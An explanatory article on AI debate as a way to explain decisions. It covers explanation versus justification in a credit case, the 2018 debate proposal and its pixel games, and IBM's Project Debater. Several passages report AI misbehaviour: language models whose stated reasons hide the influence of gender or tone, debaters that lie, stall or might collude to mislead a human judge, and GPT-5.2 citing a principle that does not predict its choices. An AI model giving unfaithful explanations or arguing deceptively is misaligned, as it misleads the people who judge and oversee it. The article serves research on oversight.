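# Debate as a way for AI systems to explain their decisions to people

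## What counts as explaining a decision, and how a debate would do it

Debate is a proposed way for artificial intelligence (AI) systems to explain their answers and decisions to people. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question and attack each other's arguments, and a person reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI suggested debate in 2018 for cases where the reasoning is too complex for the person to check alone. Whether a debate explains a decision depends on what the person wants to know about it, so this section starts with a real decision that someone disputed.

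### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, records that the company gave the customer, CK, a score and told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data. The score showed very good credit standing, yet the profiling behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay even €10 a month. The Vienna court handling her case therefore saw clear signs that the company's account contradicted the facts.

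CK might have wanted to know whether the refusal was right, which depends on whether she would have paid her bills and whether the operator had good grounds for turning her away. A justification answers this by giving reasons to think the decision was correct, whether or not those reasons played a part in producing it. Or she might have wanted to know why the system rated her as it did. For that she needed a faithful explanation, an account of what actually led the system to its decision.

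Explanation and justification often occur together. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose system declines a loan. The explanation is that the applicant's debts exceed a set share of her income. The justification is that lending above that limit would breach the bank's responsible-lending policy and burden her with debt she cannot afford. She can challenge the explanation by showing that the bank has her debts wrong, and the justification by appealing to a fair-lending norm that overrides the policy.

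A faithful explanation may not justify the decision. "The system marked you down for your neighbourhood" may be faithful, but it doesn't defend the refusal. A sound justification can also be unfaithful, which is harder to notice. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports tests in which language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, decided on loan applications. In five models, the applicant's gender shifted the decision in favour of women without appearing in the model's stated reasons. In two models, which may overlap with those five, the formality of the applicant's tone had a similar hidden effect. If such a model refused an applicant, it might give her a sound argument about her debts that left out the tone of her letter. CK seems to have received neither a justification nor a faithful explanation.

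Legal writers do not always agree on how explanation differs from justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as one part of justification, which must also show that the decision was right and just. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, treats them as separate and argues that people who apply for credit need justification more. Common explanation tools produce lists of weights or highlighted passages of text, which confuse people without training in machine learning, including lawyers. He adds, as an analogy, that nobody asks a judge which neurons fired during a verdict, since the parties want the facts, the law and an argument that connects them.

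That fairly describes what most refused applicants could use, but it is less convincing as a reason to settle for justification alone. If a model penalises people for their tone and then argues competently from their debts, reading its arguments will never reveal that tone affected the decision.

### What it would mean for the refusal to be wrong

Even the question "is it right?" has more than one sense. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines two of them by the lender's own aims. Let *y* be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. A decision is normatively correct if the lender approves her exactly when *y* is 1. The lender cannot observe *y* beforehand, so it has only her features *x*, such as age and salary, and it chooses a threshold τ based on the risk it will accept. A decision is epistemically correct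 if the lender approves her exactly when *p(x)*, the true probability of repayment given those features, exceeds τ. The actual decision uses a model's estimate of *p(x)* and the data the lender holds, and either may be inaccurate.

Suppose τ is 0.9 and the applicant's true probability of repayment is 0.93. Approving her is epistemically correct. If she later loses her job and defaults, the approval is normatively incorrect but still epistemically correct. If the lender has recorded her salary wrongly and the model returns 0.85, the lender will refuse her, and she has a legitimate complaint whether or not she later loses her job.

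Standard explanation tools help little with that complaint. They show how a model's output varies with its input. An applicant might learn from one of them that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chance of approval, which sounds absurd. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, this shows at most that the model errs somewhere near her case, not that it erred in her case itself. They name three kinds of evidence that do bear on whether it did: equally well-supported models that disagree about her, false entries in her data, and neglected facts that override the rest. An opponent in a debate would have a reason to look for such evidence, while a system that only explains its own refusal does not.

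### What European law asks for

In CK's case (C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 on what companies must tell people about automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main law on personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Companies cannot meet this duty by providing a complex formula or describing every computational step, because neither is concise and intelligible, and the complexity of a system does not excuse them from it. Telling the person how far different data about her would have changed the result could be enough.

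The court said the right exists because people must understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it. The court also said that if the profiling that led to CK's refusal differed from the "equal weighting" result she received, the company must explain how it arrived at that profiling. A company that pleads trade secrecy must hand the material to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

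Górski points out that the newer Consumer Credit Directive requires an explanation whenever assessing a borrower involves automated processing of personal data, while the older right covers decisions based solely on such processing. The directive's provisions apply from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

The words "actually applied" make the older right mainly a right to a faithful explanation. Their purpose is to let people contest the decision, which also requires a justification.

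### A debate in its simplest form

Suppose that two AI debaters had argued over whether CK was likely to pay €10 a month for her contract. One answers no and the other yes, and a person with no expertise in credit scoring acts as judge. The debate could follow the procedure used with human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The judge first states how probable she finds each answer, and each debater writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. Then the judge, one debater and the other take turns, with the judge asking questions and updating her probabilities. When she ends the debate, her last probabilities become the verdict. The debater who answers no might cite an unpaid bill, and the other might reply that the bill belongs to another person of the same name.

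Points give everyone a reason to play properly. The judge's score is

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that she finally gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who puts 80% on the correct answer after two continuations scores about −0.42. If she puts 80% on the wrong answer, she scores about −2.42. Under this rule she does best on average by reporting what she really believes, and the small charge for each round stops her from prolonging the debate for little gain. A debater's score is simply log₂ of the probability that the judge gives to that debater's answer. Nothing in it rewards truth directly. Truth pays only if the opponent can expose false claims and the judge can follow the exposure.

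A single explanation lacks that check. Its reader has to notice unaided what is false or missing, and CK would have needed the company's data to do that. Debate also differs from explanation in its aim. Demollin, Shaheen and colleagues (2020), in *Argumentation Theoretical Frameworks for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, borrow a distinction from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton. In a persuasion dialogue, one party tries to win the other over to a disputed conclusion, while an explanation helps somebody understand a conclusion she already accepts. By this standard, a debate about CK's ability to pay is persuasion. It would produce justifications for and against the refusal, and it might reach the right answer without examining the procedure that produced her rating. To satisfy the Luxembourg court, the debaters would have to argue about a different question, such as whether her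 address largely determined her score, and they would need evidence from inside the system.

### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer, right or wrong. Michael and colleagues assigned the adviser the correct answer half the time and let the judge question the adviser. They doubled the adviser's limits on length and quotation so a round contained as much argument as a round of debate. They meant consultancy to represent the worst case of a common training method, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to give answers that sound right, whether or not they are true.

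Deciding by coin toss which answer the adviser defends keeps the experiment clean, but it makes the comparison rather harsh on consultancy. A judge who always believes the adviser will be right only half the time, whereas an ordinary AI system may be right far more often. Beating consultancy therefore does not show that debate beats an explanation from a system that is usually correct. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes published criticism of consultancy as a baseline. Researchers have also tried an open version, in which the adviser chooses its own answer.

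Debate also lets the judge hear both sides and lets each side answer the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen and colleagues, 2024) separates these two changes with a "double consultancy", in which one judge reads independent arguments for both answers, with no replies. If debate does better than this, the replies are probably responsible; otherwise, the judge may only have needed to see both cases.

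### Measuring whether the person understood more

Comprehension here means what a person can do after an explanation that she could not do before. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. With two answers, guessing yields 50%. Accuracy doesn't show why the judge chose an answer, and she may have just trusted the more confident writer. Measuring it also requires a known correct answer, which some decisions lack. When a lender refuses a loan, for example, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

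A judge may also have known the answer before reading. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, therefore asked people for their answer before and after reading, and arranged for about half to start with a correct general belief about the topic and half with an incorrect one. The difference in accuracy between the two answers is the gain over prior belief. If a debate corrects ten people and misleads ten others, the average gain is zero, so it is better to count the changes in each direction as well. Someone who was right from the start also adds nothing to the gain, even if she now understands for the first time why she was right.

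A well-calibrated judge is correct in about 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence. Explanations can make calibration worse without changing any answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people estimated how likely a language model's answers were to be correct, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length brought no extra accuracy. Calibration alone doesn't make a judge useful, since a judge who answers "50%" to every two-way question is perfectly calibrated. The study therefore also measured how well people told correct answers from incorrect ones.

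Being able to answer related questions is closer to what people ordinarily call understanding. In one example from Carro and colleagues, a judge reads a debate on whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely supported exploratory research. She is then asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If she has learned that supersonic airliners flew, that fact alone will probably lead her to the correct answer, even if she remembers none of the argument. A correct answer shows that she applied a belief from the debate to a new question, but it doesn't show that she could reason about the subject.

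A judge could do well on every measure described so far and still know nothing about the AI system. If the aim is a faithful explanation, the natural test is whether she can predict what the system will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of this test. In forward prediction, a person sees an input with an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual prediction, she sees one decision with its explanation and predicts what the system would do if the input changed, for instance if CK had been ten years older. Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) says that for such a test to be fair, the test cases must differ from the explained ones, the results must be compared with those of people who saw the same cases without explanations, and the system must be wrong often enough that people cannot succeed by giving the true answer.

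Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation improves predictions from 80% to 85% accuracy, it has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. Across 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' explanations of their own answers closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, chose to do nothing, citing a principle of not actively intervening. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. The principle was a reasonable justification for the first choice, but anyone relying on it would have predicted the second choice wrongly.

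The predictors in that study were AI models, and people may not gain as much. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 volunteers predict how GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, would answer follow-up questions. When they saw explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some abandoned a correct guess because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. The AI judge in the same study agreed with the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time, so it is a weak substitute for them.

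Prediction is still an indirect test of faithfulness. If people in one district also tend to have high debts, an explanation that cites debt will predict many refusals that were actually caused by the address. A test can catch this only if it varies the address while holding the debts fixed. Asking people whether they found the explanation good is not a reliable substitute, because Hase and Bansal found that users' ratings did not predict how much explanations helped them in counterfactual prediction.

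## The 2018 proposal and its image-guessing games

Debate grew out of the problem that a person who cannot check an answer may be unable to check its explanation either. Geoffrey Irving, then a researcher at OpenAI, described how he arrived at the idea in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He wanted to train AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot judge directly. A developer could train a system to answer questions and add a module that explains the answers. If people found the explanations too hard, the developer could add another module to explain the explanations, and so on. For a long time this seemed ridiculous to Irving, because each module made the system more complicated and it was unclear when to stop adding them.

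He changed his mind after DeepMind's program AlphaGo became very strong at the board game Go. AlphaGo searched through moves and replies during training, which was part of why the training worked. Irving saw that the explanation module could look for flaws in the answer, and the next module for flaws in those criticisms. Each would then gain exactly what the other lost, making the contest zero-sum, and machine learning was already good at zero-sum games. Irving replaced the endless series of modules with two players taking turns. A single model could learn both parts through self-play, in which it plays against itself and learns from the results.

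This step also changed what the person reads. The exchange will focus on the points where the answer is easiest to attack, which may not be the points the person most needs explained.

### The rules of the game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge picks whoever said the most useful true thing. The researchers considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seemed honest, but nobody can define honesty in advance, so the two might learn to support each other's lies.

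Each debater chooses which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one. Either may also argue that nobody can settle the question, as long as it can defend that claim against the opponent. In their experiments, however, the researchers made one debater lie to test whether the honest one would win.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar must keep a story consistent with everything the judge can check, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If the claim holds, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible, and training should push both debaters towards doing so. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a given setting. They also said that training might fail even if it does. Once both debaters always tell the truth, they get no practice at exposing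 lies and may forget how, so one of them could start lying again and win for a while.

The researchers meant the game mainly as a way to train AI systems. After training, a debater could give its opening answer and stop, because a good player's first move is already the best answer it can defend. A person who used the system this way would receive no argument. In the interview, Irving described another use, in which a person judges several debates herself on a question she cares about to see why the answer holds. Only this use could explain anything to her, but it takes her much more time.

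### Why one line of argument might be enough

Suppose a person asks where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins.

The judge may have felt sure after each of these statements, and each time the next one could have changed her mind. The debate should therefore continue after she first feels able to decide, until a debater has nothing left that could sway her. Alice is also not allowed to switch from Alaska to Hawaii, since that would concede that Bali was better than Alaska.

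The debaters raised only some of the possible arguments. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which Irving wrote with Amanda Askell, the same question leads to a different exchange. One debater objects that Bali is too hot, and the other replies that the person prefers too hot to too cold. The first then says that Alaska is pleasant in summer, and the second points out that it is January. All the possible exchanges form a tree in which every reply opens a new branch. The full reason for choosing Bali is the whole tree, which would take too long for anyone to read.

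One path can represent the whole tree if both debaters choose their moves well. Alice wants to win, so she raises the objection she expects to be strongest. If it fails, her weaker ones would presumably have failed too. Similarly, a beginner who cannot see why a Go move is good can judge it by watching two strong players continue from it and counting the score at the end.

The reliability of the inference depends on the debaters' skill. Irving gave the example of a claim that there are no black swans. If a black swan exists but Bob is too weak to find it, nobody will refute Alice's false claim, and the judge will see the same result as if it were true.

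Short debates also require judges to follow an unusual rule that lets a debater win by exposing one bad point, even if the opponent made several other points. Irving and colleagues worried that judges might still believe an emotionally convincing point after the opponent had shown that a less striking one was misleading. The rule also works poorly when a conclusion rests on many weak clues, as a credit assessment often does, because refuting one clue may hardly matter. The researchers suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak clue only if the debater had overstated it. They added that people often judge arguments about probability poorly.

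### What a perfect debate could settle

Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They treated the judge as a computer that can run only fairly quick checks, meaning checks whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

The class P contains the problems such a computer can solve alone. NP contains the problems for which it can check a solution that somebody else supplies. For instance, filling in a very large sudoku grid may take an enormous amount of time, but checking a completed grid is easy. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes P and NP, as well as problems that appear far harder, such as finding perfect play in a version of Go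 with a limited number of moves.

The researchers matched P with tasks where people can show the system the right answer, and NP with tasks where they can recognise a good answer once they see it. Debate goes further because an opponent replies. Let *H(q, x, y)* be 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question *q* after Alice says *x* and Bob replies *y*. Alice can be sure of winning if

∃*x* ∀*y* : *H(q, x, y)* = 1.

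In words, Alice has a statement *x* that wins whatever Bob replies. Each further round adds another "there is a statement" and another "for every reply". If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, these formulas cover all of PSPACE. A judge who can only make quick checks could therefore reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE with the help of two perfect debaters.

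For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 7 prime numbers from 1 to 16. Primes are numbers greater than 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves, and there are actually 6 in this range (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Bob disputes her total, so Alice must give a separate count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to 7. Because the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice must split that half the same way.

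| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the halves | True counts for the halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 1–8: 4; 9–16: 3 | 4 and 2 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 9–12: 2; 13–16: 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 9–10: 1; 11–12: 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 9: 1; 10: 0 | 0 and 0 |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to claiming that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Bob wins. Alice could have placed the extra prime elsewhere, but she had to assign it to some number. If she had started with 6 and counted truthfully, Bob could have disputed any range and would always have ended at a number she had classified correctly. For a range of about a million numbers, the debate takes only 20 halvings, and the judge still tests just one number.

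The judge reaches the right verdict and knows that 7 is wrong, but the exchange does not establish that the total is 6 or make her any better at counting the primes up to 20. Even if Alice had claimed 6 and won, the judge's only reason to believe that answer would be her trust that Bob would have found any error.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) traces the mathematics behind the proposal to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues, which used other terms. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little of a debate the judge has to inspect. One debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. By their calculation, the judge must look at around 20 bits for a million-bit input, however hard the problem is.

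These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it is still an open question whether debates between real language models can be as efficient. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that Barnes had found a serious obstacle by 2020: when debaters are equally strong but have limited computing power, an honest one may be unable to find the error in a long argument. Irving and colleagues offered the comparison with PSPACE only as an analogy.

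### Arguing with pixels

In 2018 language models were too weak to debate in words, so the researchers tested the idea on pictures. They also had no debaters more able than the judge, so they instead let the debaters see information that the judge could not, which made this an early hidden-information test.

The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, white on black. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few non-black pixels chosen at random. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. One debater had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge as they searched.

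In the main version, each debater declared a digit, then they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. The judge compared how well the revealed pixels fitted the two declared digits and ignored the other eight. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's post announcing the work, shows a game about a picture of a 5. Alice claims it is a 6 and reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share. Bob reveals pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none, and the judge correctly chooses 5.

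The honest debater won 88.9% of the games with six pixels and 85.2% with four. In another version, the liar played without declaring a digit, and the judge chose among all ten digits. The liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The honest debater won an average of 74.4% of these games with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

| Pixels revealed | First to move | Honest wins, liar not committed | Honest wins, liar committed |
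|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

A liar who hasn't committed to a digit can work towards an 8, then switch to a 9 if the pixels fit a 9 better. Once the liar has committed, the honest debater can choose pixels that rule out that digit. The ban on switching from Alaska to Hawaii has the same purpose.

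For each picture, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the honest debater had to win all nine for the picture to count in its favor. This makes it fairer to compare a judge who chooses between two digits with one who chooses among ten.

The choice of baseline is a bigger limitation. When the judge worked alone, it saw random pixels, whereas in the debate a player who knew the truth and could consult the judge chose half of them. Some of the improvement may come from this selection rather than from the contest. An honest adviser choosing all six pixels would probably have done better still, though the judge could not have told that adviser from a dishonest one. The experiment does establish that the judge did better with selected pixels than with random ones, even though a dishonest player had chosen half of them.

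OpenAI's explanation was that a picture probably contains more pixels that convincingly show the true digit than a false one. Most of the lies that succeeded were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, and the judge was especially easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. This may be because the debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest debater couldn't disprove an 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white.

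### When the evidence cannot lie

A debater in the digit game could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show, since every pixel was genuine. People arguing in words can also say things that are false, vague or impossible to check. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether lying would still be the harder task in debates that include statements people can't easily check. The digit judge also avoided problems that a human judge can face, such as having a stake in the answer, being swayed by good writing or having to understand sentences.

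A debate can end in a wrong verdict even when all the evidence is true. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a mathematical version of the pixel game in which debaters cannot lie about the facts and the judge draws the correct inference from each fact revealed. If each debater has *N* moves and the answer depends on at most *N* facts, an honest debater can reveal them all and the verdict will be correct. If the answer depends on one more fact, the verdict can be completely wrong.

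Suppose the question is whether 20 particular pixels are all white, and they are. With nine moves, the honest debater can show nine of them. A judge who thinks each of the other eleven is equally likely to be black or white will give the true answer a probability of only about 1 in 2,000. The liar can keep it that low by revealing only pixels from elsewhere in the picture. If the question is whether the number of white pixels is odd, the same judge will stay at 50% as long as even one pixel is hidden. A judge who expects hidden pixels to be black will feel confident throughout, but will reverse her verdict every time a white one is revealed.

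A dishonest debater can also stall. Kovařík and Carey describe objections that look serious and have a good answer, but giving that answer uses up the honest debater's turn. Alice's remark about the passport would have worked this way if the debate had ended before Bob could mention the expedited service.

"AI safety via debate" suggests that a debate is probably not tracking the truth if swapping the order of the debaters changes the result a great deal. The digit results fit this well. With four pixels and an uncommitted liar, the honest debater won 17.4 percentage points more often when the liar moved first. With a committed liar, the difference was only 2.9 points.

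Kovařík and Carey's model leaves out broader claims, such as "this brown patch is the dog's ear", that an opponent can later hold a debater to. They thought such commitments might be critical to debate's success.

### Cat or dog?

Irving and colleagues built a website where two people debated a photograph of a cat or a dog before a judge who could not see it. The debaters could make any claim, true or false, and mark rectangles that the judge saw on a blank background. Each debater could reveal one pixel of the photograph per debate.

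In the researchers' example, Alice truthfully says that the picture shows a cat and a small rectangle contains its green eye. Bob, who claims the picture shows a dog, cannot admit that there is an eye there, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice points out that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to invent an explanation for those places too. The dispute narrows to a single pixel that he cannot plausibly explain, and Alice reveals it.

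Although each debater can reveal only one pixel, the two can establish many facts about the image without revealing the pixels concerned. If Alice misstates the colour of a spot, Bob can win at once by revealing it. If he does not, the judge can infer that Alice told the truth.

The honest debater usually won OpenAI's games, but these were informal and the researchers published no win rates. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, because people find it hard to make up a detailed lie quickly. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell doubted that the result would carry over to AI. If a judge asked both players to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the picture as possible, a person pretending it showed a dog would probably stumble, but an AI debater might not. The honest debaters may therefore have won partly because their opponents were human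 and couldn't invent details fast enough.

Both games also ended with something the judge could see for herself. Irving and colleagues noted that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss if the judge never sees the coin.

### Would the judge understand the debate?

The researchers raised this doubt themselves, using the example of a mathematical proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Her opponent, Bob, replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know what most of the words mean, so the debaters must continue until they disagree about a step simple enough for her to check.

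Even that step may contain unfamiliar terms. Suppose both debaters accept that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows and give Bob the win. Alice cannot avoid losing by rejecting the earlier statements one after another, because she began by identifying the first mistake.

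The judge would be right but would understand only the form of the argument. She could not answer a related question about functors or explain why the whole proof works. Irving and colleagues expected the example to make readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that looked logical but contained a hidden flaw.

Long debates create a similar difficulty. The researchers imagined a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory this may suffice, just as someone can referee a Go game by checking that each move is legal and counting the final score. But they thought people judging this way might make more mistakes in practice. They would accept a judge who admitted that she could not decide, but they feared that a debater might deceive her.

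They also worried about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may have to argue against it from premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and Askell later suggested that debate might amplify whatever abilities judges already have, helping good judges overcome their biases and making weak ones worse. They did not know which group most people belong to.

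In a small trial by Irving and Askell, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated a technical question before a lay judge, who sided with the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater did not notice. In a second debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout.

A debate would not necessarily be a faithful explanation either. Irving acknowledged to the Future of Life Institute that debaters might rationalise, but he hoped that a debater could eventually point to evidence inside its opponent's workings.

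### Doubts from outside

OpenAI announced the proposal on 3 May 2018. The same day, MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave?* described it as a way to make AI systems account for their actions. For example, if a system defending a network against hackers did something too complex for a person to follow, the person could watch a second system dispute whether the action was wise. Vincent Conitzer, who studied the ethics of AI at Duke University, thought the work was promising but at an early stage. He said that if researchers succeeded in building AI systems that could explain their decisions, those systems could contribute greatly to the responsible use of AI.

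Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, found the idea interesting but suspected a contradiction. The AI systems may already need a solid grasp of human values to debate questions of value in terms a person can understand, and that grasp is part of what the debates were supposed to teach them. The objection is weaker if understanding values is distinct from acting on them. A lawyer can know what will move a jury without sharing its values, and debate is meant to make AI systems use such knowledge to support the truth.

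Procaccia's objection is harder to answer when no person judges. Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues planned to train a model to predict people's verdicts and let it judge most debates. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that if this model needed human-level judgement before anyone could train the debaters, researchers would first have to solve the problem of human values for the judge. He hoped judging would be easier than debating, because checking whether one statement is consistent with the next is easier than carrying out a long chain of reasoning, but he considered the question unresolved.

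Iyad Rahwan, of the MIT Media Lab, warned that two AI systems might argue in circles. This cannot happen in the prime-counting debate, because every challenge halves the range, but nothing guarantees similar progress in the holiday debate. A limit on the number of turns would stop the argument without settling it. Irving and colleagues proposed asking the judge for her opinion after various statements. If each new statement still reverses her opinion near the end, the debate has failed to converge.

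Rahwan also said that nobody had yet worked out how to automate argument in natural language. The researchers agreed, and had used pictures for that reason. Language models have since made such argument possible, but in 2018 the AI debaters could only reveal pixels to another program, and only people debated in words.

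## Machines that produce arguments, from Project Debater to language models

In May 2018, when Rahwan called automated argument in natural language unsolved, IBM had been working on it for about six years. The following month its system, Project Debater, argued against two Israeli debating champions before some 50 journalists. The project involved seven years of work and more than 50 research papers, according to TWIML AI's *Advancing NLP with Project Debater with Noam Slonim* (2021). A language model can now write the same kind of speech from a one-line request.

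### Four modules and 400 million articles

To argue a position on its own, a program had to find relevant material, work out which side each piece supported, put the pieces in order, understand the opponent and reply. Most research papers had dealt with only one of these tasks, according to IBM's tutorial *Advances in Debating Technologies* (2021). Slonim, Bilu and colleagues thought it implausible that a single neural network could do them all, so they divided the work among four modules (*An autonomous debating system*, 2021).

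The argument-mining module searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence. A claim is a short statement that clearly takes a side on the motion, the proposal under debate. Evidence is a sentence that supports or contests the motion and gives some sign of whether a belief is true, instead of merely asserting it. Neural networks ranked the sentences by how likely they were to be relevant arguments, then other components decided which side each one favoured. Chris Reed, the only academic at the 2018 event, wrote in The Conversation that this last step is remarkably hard to automate. For example, "Preschool costs less than prison" supports subsidizing preschool without mentioning subsidies.

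A second module held quotations, analogies and arguments that recur across many topics, such as the warning that a ban will create a black market. People had written or edited these texts.

Before the opponent spoke, the rebuttal module listed claims the opponent might make and found a response to each. IBM's speech-recognition software then transcribed the opponent's speech, and the module looked for the predicted claims in the transcript. If the opponent made a point not on the list, the system could at best give a stock reply to a keyword such as "harmful".

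The last module removed repetition, grouped the remaining arguments by theme and filled in a template paragraph by paragraph. Across 78 motions, 41.8% of the words came from mined sentences, 27.0% from the store of general arguments, 17.6% from canned text and only 11.3% from rebuttal.

### The debate with Harish Natarajan

On 11 February 2019, Project Debater faced Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world championships, before an audience of about 800, according to Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*. The motion was that preschool should be subsidised. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave two speeches of up to four minutes each and a closing statement of up to two minutes.

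Project Debater argued for preschool subsidies, citing studies and saying that preschool helps break the cycle of poverty. Natarajan answered that such subsidies too often become giveaways to the middle class (Los Angeles Times, *IBM artificial intelligence system debates a human and loses — but barely*, 2019). He also attacked specific points in the machine's speech, including its assumption that the government could afford every helpful programme. CNN's reporter (2019) thought the machine's rebuttal was more like a continuation of its opening speech, and that its best counterarguments came only in the closing statement.

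Before the debate, 79% of the audience supported the motion and 13% opposed it. Afterwards, 62% supported it and 30% opposed it. The winner was whoever gained more percentage points, so Natarajan won. The starting position favoured him heavily because, as Slonim and colleagues noted, he had 87% of the audience left to persuade and Project Debater had 21%.

When asked what they had learned, more than half of the audience said that Project Debater had enriched their knowledge of the subject, and about 20% said so of Natarajan, according to VentureBeat (2019). The audience still moved away from Project Debater's position. This is weak evidence about comprehension, because nobody tested what the audience had learned and the motion has no known correct answer against which to check their verdict. It does suggest that supplying facts and winning an argument are separate skills. Natarajan was better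 at replying to his opponent, which is the part of a debate that is supposed to expose errors.

Project Debater dated a quotation from the Australian prime minister Gough Whitlam to 1973, but iTnews' *IBM's Project Debater loses live debate to human champion* traced it to a 1972 speech. The error is trivial, but the modules that Slonim and colleagues describe selected sentences for their relevance, quality and which side they supported, without checking whether they were true.

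### What Project Debater could and could not do

A single evening's performance is weak evidence of a system's general ability, so Slonim and colleagues also tested Project Debater on 78 motions. They collected up to nine opening speeches for each motion. Fifteen crowd workers read each speech without knowing its source and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that it was a good opening speech for the topic. Project Debater scored higher than every alternative except human experts, who did somewhat better. The alternatives included GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that the researchers had adapted for the task.

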